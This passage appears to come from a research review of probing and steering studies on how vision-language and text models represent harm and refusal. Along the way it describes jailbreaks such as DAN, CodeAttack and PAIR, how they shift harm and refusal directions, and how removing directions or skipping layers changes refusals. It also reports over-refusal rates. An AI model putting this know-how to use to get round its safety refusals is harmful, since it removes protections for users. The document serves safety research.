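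All the control's requests to describe come from a bank of eight questions, so a probe could learn to recognise those eight. Zhang and colleagues did not test the probe on new questions. They also found that probes trained on one public benchmark had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.67 on another, while probes trained on the target benchmark had 0.80 to 0.98. But all these probes read only image tokens, so the drop does not show how well a signal for joint harm would transfer.

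### Probes on models trained to refuse joint harm

Lee and colleagues probed models that they had first trained to refuse joint harm. Without that training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B responded safely to 26.3 per cent of the SIUO pairs and LLaVA-1.5-7B to 13.2 per cent. To create training data, a larger VLM searched 122,218 ordinary photographs for ones that could make an innocent question harmful. It wrote 8,211 candidates, of which 3,244 failed a first check because the question already sounded harmful without the picture. The 710 photographs that passed all the checks were each paired with a harmful question and a refusal, and with an ordinary question and a helpful answer.

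After training on these 1,420 examples, the models responded safely to 69.5 and 73.7 per cent of the SIUO pairs. They also refused 7.0 and 6.3 per cent of the harmless requests in VLGuard, up from 0.2 per cent. The models could have learned a rule about the wording alone, because each photograph in the training data came with one question to refuse and one to answer. Lee and colleagues state that the trained models answer the three harmless versions of each SIUO item, which would mean the models do use the picture.

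The probes use the average hidden state of the text tokens that follow the image, in layers 14 to 27. Their directions come from half of the SIUO items and were tested on the other half, with all versions of an item kept in the same half. The table gives the AUROC for separating the harmful version from the harmless ones at the best layer.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 1.000 | 0.899 |
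| Linear discriminant analysis | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| Difference of means | 0.829 | 0.845 |
| Four random directions | 0.678 | 0.669 |

Random directions score above 0.5 partly because the hidden states differ in many ways between versions and partly because picking the best of 14 layers favours lucky results. The trained probes score well above the random directions on items they had not seen, so these models contain a linear signal that identifies the harmful combination.

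It is less clear what the signal represents. A probe could pick out the harmful pair by recognising the SIUO image and the SIUO question separately and adding the two scores, without detecting any interaction between them. The harmful pair may also be the only one in which the question fits the picture, in which case even a true interaction could reflect that fit instead of harm. For example, asking whether to lie down here makes sense in front of a railway track, but less so in front of a randomly chosen replacement. MSSBench avoids this second problem because its requests suit both the safe and the hazardous scene.

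Refusal is another confound. The trained Qwen model responded safely to 76.2 per cent of the harmful versions in the test half, and it supposedly answers all the others, so the label "harmful" nearly coincides with whether the model is about to refuse. Probing the original Qwen model, which responded unsafely to about three quarters of the pairs, would have largely separated harmfulness from refusal.

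Lee and colleagues also average ξ over items, which cancels the image and prompt effects and gives a direction that would settle part of the question. They include this direction among their methods, but their tables of detection and intervention results omit it, so the strength of the interaction remains unknown.

Removing the reported directions had little effect on refusals. In Qwen, removing the directions that perfectly separated the versions lowered the share of safe responses by 2.5 to 7.5 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 10.5. With 80 test items, 2.5 points is two responses. The drops listed for five of the methods are the same in Qwen and LLaVA to one decimal place, so one set may be a copy of the other. Still, the Qwen results suggest that the model does not need the directions that best separate the versions to refuse.

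### Refusal words and everyday scenes

*Reading Scene States* used HiddenDetect's refusal words instead of a trained probe. In one of its seven types of harmful task, a photograph shows a situation and the question asks about it without stating the harmful aim. The photograph may be suspicious by itself, so this is a looser test of combined harm than SIUO.

In all three models, the layer-by-layer scores for these scenes most resembled those for generated pictures of the harmful subject. The small gap between the two sets of scores in the late layers could suggest that implied harm prompts a slightly weaker refusal signal. But because all seven forms are harmful, and the same scenes were not paired with a harmless question, the scores cannot show whether the model detects the harm in the combination at all.

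The scores also depend on the words the model has already written. After eight tokens of its own answer, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.0033 lower on scenes than on images with optimised noise. When the researchers forced it to begin both answers with the same eight tokens, scenes scored 0.0003 higher. In InternVL3.5, switching from one fixed opening to another reversed whether scenes or generated pictures scored higher. Much of the apparent difference between types of input therefore came from differences in the answers.

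### Models that describe both parts and miss the harm

VLMs' written answers show where they can fail to combine image and text. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh et al., 2026) introduces MuPHI, a set of 1,630 pictures, each with a short text printed on it. In 659 of them, harm arises only from the picture and text together. One pairs a picture of a machine producing hundred-dollar bills with the words "look like a million bucks", which hints at counterfeiting. The harmless versions put a different phrase on the same picture.

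When asked directly whether each example was harmful, six open VLMs had macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes) between 45.9 and 67.3, where guessing gives 50. GPT-5.5 scored 81.1. Instructing the models to describe the picture and the text separately before judging the combination raised the open models' scores by 17.5 points on average but lowered GPT-5.5's score by 3.4.

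Saha and colleagues then had a language model grade the VLMs' explanations of 96 examples against explanations that people had edited. At least 87.5 per cent of the explanations described the picture and the text adequately, but only 52.1 to 76.0 per cent, depending on the model and the instructions, identified how the combination caused harm. In the banknote example, one model recognised the machine, the bills and the idiom but concluded that the text was a harmless joke about money. On pairs that share a picture but have opposite labels, no open model judged both versions correctly more than 35 per cent of the time.

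As in the additive example, if a model represents the banknotes and the idiom separately, a trained probe could add the two clues together even if the model never connects them in its answer. MuPHI measures answers, not hidden states, so whether a probe could do this on its examples is untested.

Detectors trained on MuPHI's labels learned to recognise its harmful examples, but much of what they learned did not transfer to memes from the internet. The table gives their macro-F1 scores on MuPHI and on three collections of internet memes. ProCap and RGCL are existing detectors of hateful memes.

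| Detector trained on MuPHI | MuPHI test set | Average on three other collections |
|---|---|---|
| ProCap | 89.6 | 41.8 |
| RGCL | 90.2 | 37.7 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.6 | 59.6 |

A text shortcut may have inflated the results in the middle column. For most of the harmless versions, a language model wrote short positive phrases, often uplifting or responsible in tone. A detector could recognise that tone without using the image, as the probe with a grey image did on Zhang and colleagues' pairs. A classifier trained on the phrases alone would show how much the shortcut contributes.

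The results in the last column reflect several causes. Many internet memes refer to politicians or old television programmes, so a detector can fail on them for lack of background knowledge. Transfer from the meme collections to MuPHI was better. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 47.6 on MuPHI without training and 74.5 to 78.0 after training on any one of the meme collections. Saha and colleagues also rewarded models for connecting picture and text in their reasoning. This raised scores on unfamiliar collections by an average of 2.5 points when the training data came from MuPHI or either of two meme collections, but usually lowered them when it came from the third.

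### A test that addition cannot pass

Every four-cell design above has one harmful cell and three harmless ones, a pattern that a sum of two clues can always produce. Such a sum cannot produce the pattern in a crossover design. For example, one photograph might show a bowl of grapes and another a bowl of plain peanuts, with the questions "Can I give these to my dog?" and "Can I give these to my friend with a nut allergy?" Grapes are poisonous to dogs and peanuts are dangerous for the friend, but the other two combinations are harmless.

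No additive probe can separate the harmful inputs from the harmless ones here. Let the grapes add g to its score, the peanuts p, the dog d and the friend f. The two harmful inputs score g + d and p + f, and the two harmless ones p + d and g + f. Both pairs have the same total, so if both harmful inputs are above the threshold, at least one harmless input must be above it too. A linear probe could separate them only if the hidden states already contained a feature for the particular combination of image and text.

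None of the VLM studies above used a crossover design. The closest result is from Wang and colleagues, who used text-only household instructions in which the danger also depended on the combination of object and place. Their probe's AUROC on new combinations was far below the near-perfect scores on the four-cell data. In VLMs, linear probes can detect joint harm when exactly one combination is harmful, but a probe could achieve most of that success by adding up separate clues from the image and the text. We don't yet know whether the fusion layers also compute a linear signal for the combination itself.

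## Whether the model acts on what the probe reads

Even if the fusion layers contain a linear signal for harm, the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the signal while keeping the request the same, then check whether the model behaves differently. Most experiments that do this for harmful requests used text-only models. Different experiments change the hidden state, the model's weights, the output of one component, or the set of layers that run.

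### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Chat formats add a few fixed tokens after the user's request to mark the end of the user's turn. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the last token of the request with the last of these fixed tokens in three text-only models. Both can draw on the whole request, but the fixed tokens matter for refusal. Without them, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 96.0 to 58.9 per cent, and the rates of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B fell by about 15 and 17 points.

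To find out what each position represents, the researchers used inputs on which harm and refusal disagree: harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They averaged the hidden states of refused harmful requests (μ_R) and of answered harmless requests (μ_A), then gave each disagreeing input the score

s = cos(h, μ_R) − cos(h, μ_A)

A positive score means that the input lies closer to the refused harmful requests. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered scored positive on average and harmless ones that it refused scored negative, so the hidden states grouped by harm. At the last fixed token, the signs were reversed, so the hidden states grouped by refusal.

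The layer-by-layer studies of VLMs by Liang, Jiang and Wang and their colleagues all use activations at the last input token. If VLMs resemble these text models, a probe at that position may have learned to detect that the model is about to refuse.

The grouping is only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues steered the models. They computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last fixed token. Adding either direction to the hidden states of harmless requests produced refusals. To distinguish the two, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. For a harmless request about "killing" the lights in a room, an unsteered model answers "No". The models still answered "No" with the refusal direction added, but tended to answer with words such as "Certainly" with the harmfulness direction added.

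The change to "Certainly" is the informative result, because the unsteered model also answers "No". A direction that simply made the model more agreeable could produce "Certainly" too, but it would not make the model refuse the plain request. Together, the two effects are good evidence that these text models have a direction that influences their verdict on harm and differs from the refusal direction.

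Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, and that training a model to accept harmful requests hardly changes the harmfulness signal. A detector built on the harmfulness signal matched or beat Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate safety classifier. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* used a different baseline, the model's own refusals, which its monitors failed to beat.

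### The angle between the directions at each layer

The harmfulness and refusal directions are more distinct at some layers than at others. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between them at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model. The cosine peaked at about layer 12 and dropped through layers 20 to 28, so a probe near layer 12 would have trouble separating harm from refusal even with well-chosen labels.

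Both directions came from the same 300 AdvBench requests and 300 harmless ones, and only the token differed, so the cosine could fall simply because hidden states at the two tokens differ. Chua and colleagues partly address this problem with two more directions, computed from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies. One subtracts harmless answers from harmful ones. The other subtracts harmful answers from refusals of the same requests, so the request cannot explain the difference. At layer 27, each direction from the prompts matched its counterpart from the replies, while the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular.

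They then projected successful jailbreaks onto the harmfulness and refusal directions at layer 27. DAN, which tells the model to play an unrestricted character, scored high on harmfulness and low on refusal. CodeAttack, which hides a request in computer code, scored low on both. PAIR, which rewrites the request, scored low on harmfulness but high on refusal. The model still answered it, so a high refusal score at the end of the prompt is not enough to produce a refusal. DAN and PAIR also scored high on both directions while the model was writing its harmful answer. Chua and colleagues conclude that the signal arrives too late, but it is also possible that the projection does not control refusal at that stage.

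Their intervention changes the model's weights so that the two directions become active together. For a harmful prompt, the training loss is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref are the cosines between the hidden states and the two directions, and m is a target value. If m were 0.5 and a DAN prompt had cosines of 0.6 and 0.1, the loss would be 0.4, all of it from the refusal term. After this training, average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen2.5-7B. But the training also includes a term that teaches the model to write refusals directly, so the overall improvement does not show that the coupling caused it.

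### Which components write the refusal

After attention, each decoder layer applies a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. Attention and the MLP each add a vector to the hidden state. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), Weng, He and colleagues examined these vectors in 18 pairs of text-only models. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and its instruction-trained version.

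A probe on each added vector measured how well it separated harmful from harmless prompts. To measure refusal, the researchers converted the hidden state into vocabulary scores z and compared a set of refusal words R with a set of compliance words C:

refusal score = log Σ_R exp(z) − log Σ_C exp(z)

A component's contribution is the refusal score after it adds its vector minus the refusal score before. Suppose the refusal words are "Sorry" and "cannot", with scores of 3 and 1, and the compliance words are "Sure" and "First", each with a score of 2. The refusal score is 0.43. If an MLP raises "Sorry" to 5, the refusal score becomes 2.33, so the MLP contributed 1.89. The researchers averaged these contributions separately over harmful and harmless prompts and took the difference, which is zero for a component that favours refusal equally on every prompt.

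Probes could already separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base models, and instruction training did not systematically improve their AUROC. But the MLPs' net contribution to refusal grew in all 18 pairs of base and instruction-trained models, and the median share of their positive contributions coming from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23 to 64 per cent. Training seems to have changed how these models use the harm signal more than the signal itself, so a probe could work just as well in a model that was never trained to refuse. Part of what the probe reads may also be topic or wording, which any model needs in order to predict text.

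To test causation, Weng and colleagues replaced the outputs of earlier attention components, which shifted the refusal score at the end of the network. They then restored the later MLPs' original outputs while keeping the earlier change. If the change affects refusal through those MLPs, restoring their outputs should cancel much of the shift. Doing so removed substantially more of the shift than restoring the later attention outputs did. This supports a path from attention to MLPs, but they measured a score based on refusal words, not whether the model refused.

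In six models that write out their reasoning before they answer, harm remained decodable throughout the reasoning. The MLPs' contribution to refusal stayed weak until just before the answer, then rose sharply. The point where a probe can read harm may therefore be far from the point where the model produces the refusal, in token position as well as in layer.

On PAIR prompts, Weng and colleagues found a relatively high harm score and a weak refusal score, nearly the opposite of Chua and colleagues' result. The two groups used different models, layers and measures, so a claim that a jailbreak "hides the harm from the model" may depend on which measurement the researchers choose.

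### One later layer can reverse the outcome

Li and Harris (2026) studied text-only models that skip layers to save computation in *SafeDepth*. One of them, FlexiDepth, is based on Llama-3-8B and selects which of layers 17 to 32 to run for each token. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests, FlexiDepth gave harmful responses to 41.67 per cent of the harmful prompts, compared with 8.33 per cent for the full model.

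A linear probe on the last input token had an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 were on the harmful side of the probe's boundary at layer 20 but still received a harmful answer. The researchers also switched a single later layer on or off while the model processed the prompt. The probe at layer 16 placed a request for a fake news report about a disaster firmly on the harmful side. The model refused this request when layer 21 was running and wrote the report when it was not.

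Such reversals were rare. Skipping one layer turned six refusals into harmful answers, running a skipped layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal, and another 170 refusals did not change. The experiment shows that later computation can override a state that a probe reads as harmful, but skipping or running one layer seldom changes the outcome. Layer-skipping models are also unusual because they omit some later computation by design.

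Li and Harris also tested whether the layer-16 state influences the model's reply. They took a harmless request for a tutorial on repairing security flaws and replaced the hidden state of its last token with the state from a request about exploiting such flaws. The model's reply began like a refusal, then outlined how to repair flaws. Replacing the state with a copy of itself changed nothing, and a random vector of the same length did not produce the refusal-like opening. This is a single example, but it suggests that the state contributes to refusal but does not determine it alone.

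### Abstaining from questions the image can answer

Comparable experiments on VLMs mostly use harmless questions. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, asked three VLMs ordinary questions about pictures, with and without an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. Qwen3-VL-8B never abstained without the instruction, but with it abstained on 32 per cent of questions from VQA-v2, a general test, and 56 per cent of those from POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in a picture.

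The researchers wanted to know whether visual information was still present when the model abstained. They took the first token of the model's response and compared its score at each layer for the original image and a corrupted copy:

V = z(original) − z(corrupted)

V stayed substantial when the model abstained, but this doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the model could still "see" the answer. If the model responds "Not visible", V measures how strongly the image supports the word "Not", not whether the hidden states contain the correct answer.

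Their steering experiment is a better test. They computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state of answered questions from that of abstained ones, then subtracted or added it while the model responded. The table gives the percentages of responses before and after subtraction for two of the three models.

| Model | Questions | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VQA-v2 | 63 → 81 | 32 → 9 | 5 → 10 |
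| | GQA | 53 → 63 | 28 → 5 | 19 → 32 |
| | POPE | 41 → 68 | 56 → 1 | 3 → 33 |
| Phi-3-Vision | VQA-v2 | 34 → 39 | 44 → 33 | 22 → 28 |
| | GQA | 33 → 45 | 40 → 30 | 27 → 25 |
| | POPE | 55 → 85 | 36 → 10 | 9 → 5 |

Adding the direction increased abstention in every row, so the direction affects whether these models answer. The results only partly support the claim that the models had the right answer all along. On VQA-v2, most of Qwen3-VL's recovered answers were correct. On POPE, its correct answers rose by 27 points and its wrong answers by 30, which is about what guessing would produce on yes-or-no questions. Phi-3-Vision's recovered answers on POPE, however, were mostly right.

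Phi-3-Vision also shows that a direction can have a causal role even if a probe along it separates the inputs poorly. The questions the model answered and those it abstained on overlapped along the direction at nearly every layer, whereas the two groups separated in Qwen3-VL from the middle layers onwards. Steering along the direction changed abstention in both models.

### Steering against control directions

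Gupta and Chakraborty's main comparison has no control direction, so some other push of the same size might have had a similar effect. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, included two. They used questions that a picture cannot answer, such as questions with a false premise, and computed a direction from the questions that each VLM refused and answered without special instructions. Both groups had the same mix of question types. They then added it, scaled by a fixed strength α:

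h′ = h + α v / ||v||

One control replaced v with a random direction of the same length. The other recomputed v after shuffling the "refused" and "answered" labels within each question type. The researchers chose the layer and strength on 250 validation questions and tested on 900 others. The table gives the changes in percentage points for prompts with no added instruction. The last column instead gives the change in accuracy on MMMU, a general test of image understanding.

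| Model | Refusal rate before | Change from steering | Gain over random direction | Gain over shuffled labels | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | +8.0 | +8.1 | +9.6 | −0.46 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | +4.4 | +6.4 | +4.9 | +0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | +5.2 | +6.0 | +5.2 | +0.31 |

Steering raised refusals in all 21 comparisons (seven prompt versions per model), by 1.1 to 15.1 points. None of the models refused any of 704 requests to describe a picture, and changes in MMMU accuracy were within the margin of error. Among the VLM steering studies that cover refusal, this is the cleanest result, although the effect is small. Telling the models before the question to refuse when the image lacks evidence raised refusals by 27 to 39 points.

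As controls, the researchers ran only one random and one shuffled direction per model, on two of the seven prompt versions. Some of the gain over the controls also comes from the controls lowering refusal. With the evidence instruction before the question, steering InternVL3-2B raised refusal by 8.3 points, but the gain over the random direction was 11.9 points, so the random direction must have lowered refusal by about 3.6 points. The researchers also tested only one steering strength per model in the final experiment, which cannot show whether refusal rises steadily with steering strength.

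Suresh and colleagues caution that the direction can influence refusal, but the unmodified model may not use it to work out whether a question is answerable. Between 43 and 82 per cent of the new refusals cited missing evidence. Most of the others gave no clear reason.

### Evidence that does not reach the answer

Errors on tasks unrelated to safety show how often VLMs hold information that their answers do not reflect. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects. When a model answered incorrectly, they checked whether the image tokens covering the object contained the right answer.

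Their probe converts each image token's hidden state into a ranking of the vocabulary, then calculates the fraction of competing words that rank below the correct one. If the door is green and "green" ranks above three of four other colours, the token scores 0.75. A logistic regression combines the scores from all layers. A second probe checks whether the model has located the object, and the researchers count the evidence as present only if both probes give a positive result. The combined probes had AUROCs of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

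The probes found the evidence in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's. Because probes make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound:

share with evidence ≥ 1 − (undetected in original images) / (undetected in degraded images)

The degraded images, which have noise over the object, are used to estimate how often the probes correctly report that evidence is absent. The bound is 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 per cent for Qwen. The probes did not detect evidence in 15.6 per cent of LLaVA's original errors, so its bound implies that the noise must have raised that figure to about 69 per cent. Both bounds assume that the probes behave on noisy images much as they would on images whose evidence the model never encoded.

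They then increased attention from the text tokens to the object, which corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors in which the probes had found evidence, compared with 12 per cent of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis. But about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, so either the evidence was less usable than the probe results suggest or attention is only part of the problem.

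Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, found a similar gap when a model has to combine facts. The VLMs they tested received a grid of cards with prices, weights and compatibility rules and had to choose a set that met every condition. Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly on its own but gave a valid choice on only 19.75 per cent of the eight-card grids. Probes on the last prompt token could partly identify which cards belonged to the right set, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73 on those grids. Probes that predicted whether the model's answer would be valid scored only 0.52 to 0.61.

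To test the role of the hidden states, Dai and colleagues took grids that a model had solved and changed one card outside the solution so that it looked tempting but was incompatible with the others. In the cases where the model then failed, they replaced the hidden states of the altered prompt with those from the original grid or, as a control, from an unrelated grid. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with four cards, the original states restored a valid answer in 96 per cent of cases at the first layer, 88 per cent at layer 24 and 3 per cent at layer 27 (counting from zero). The unrelated states restored no valid answers at the first layer.

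Success at the first layer is unsurprising, since replacing every prompt state there is almost the same as showing the original grid. The sharp drop between layers 24 and 27 probably occurs because the answer's tokens have already received the relevant information from the prompt by then. A signal that a probe finds in the prompt at a later layer may therefore no longer affect the answer, and the same could be true of a signal that a safety probe finds.

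### What would make it a decision boundary

A decision boundary is the surface on which a classifier's output changes, so every linear probe has one. *JailBound* and similar papers apply the phrase to the VLM itself, which implies that the model switches between answering and refusing at that surface. The results above give several reasons to doubt that a probe's accuracy can show this. The hidden states may group by refusal rather than harm, later layers can reverse the outcome, and a model can contain the relevant facts without combining them.

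An experiment to justify the phrase "safety boundary" would start by training a probe on harmful requests and matched controls. The set should include harmful requests that the VLM answers and harmless ones that it refuses, so that the labels for harm and refusal sometimes differ. The researchers would fix the layer, token and threshold before using the test set.

The experimenters would then move each test input towards and past the boundary in steps. If D is an input's distance from the boundary, positive on the harmful side, adding α w/||w|| to its hidden state changes the distance to D + α. An input at a distance of 1.6, for example, reaches the boundary after a shift of −1.6. If the model uses this boundary to decide whether to refuse, refusals should change most steeply where D + α is close to zero. If refusals of the example input change only after a shift of −8, the direction affects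 refusal, but the model switches between refusing and answering at a different point. D'Incà and colleagues' re-centring results suggest that this could easily happen with images.

Researchers should test a wide range of shift sizes in both directions. If the model acts on what the probe reads, shifting harmful requests to the safe side should stop refusals, and shifting harmless ones to the harmful side should cause them. With 200 requests at each shift size, a refusal rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points, so detecting small effects would take more requests. Researchers should also compare shifting only the last token with shifting all of them, because later layers can recover the same information from the unshifted tokens.

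Outperforming one random direction is a weak test of whether the model uses a direction. In 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 0.017, so a random push usually has little effect along the directions the model uses. Better controls include many directions computed from shuffled labels and a direction for a property unrelated to harm. The directions that Lee and colleagues removed from Qwen2.5-VL fail even the weak test, since removing random directions reduced safe responses more.

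Finally, the push should leave the rest of the model's behaviour intact. The model should stay as accurate on general image questions and as fluent as before, and small pushes should not make it refuse harmless requests that lie far from the boundary. Zhao and colleagues' added question would settle whether the boundary is for harm or for refusal. If a push changes refusals but not the model's answer about whether the request could cause harm, the probe has found a boundary for refusal.

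The table compares four VLM intervention studies against these requirements. The drift-correction study is by Guo and colleagues, and the five-model audit is by Yin and colleagues.

| Study | Source of the direction | Sizes of push | Control directions | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues | Refused and answered harmless questions | One per model | One random, one shuffled | No loss detected |
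| Gupta and Chakraborty | Abstained and answered harmless questions | Both signs, mainly one size | None in the main comparison | More wrong answers in some tests |
| Guo and colleagues | Shift from text to other inputs | Several | None in the comparison of sizes | Large pushes damaged general ability |
| Yin and colleagues | Shift caused by adding an image | One, scaled to each request | Random, beaten in 13 of 15 cases | Varied with model and layer |

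Unlike Lee and colleagues, none of the four took its direction from a probe trained to separate harmful from harmless inputs.
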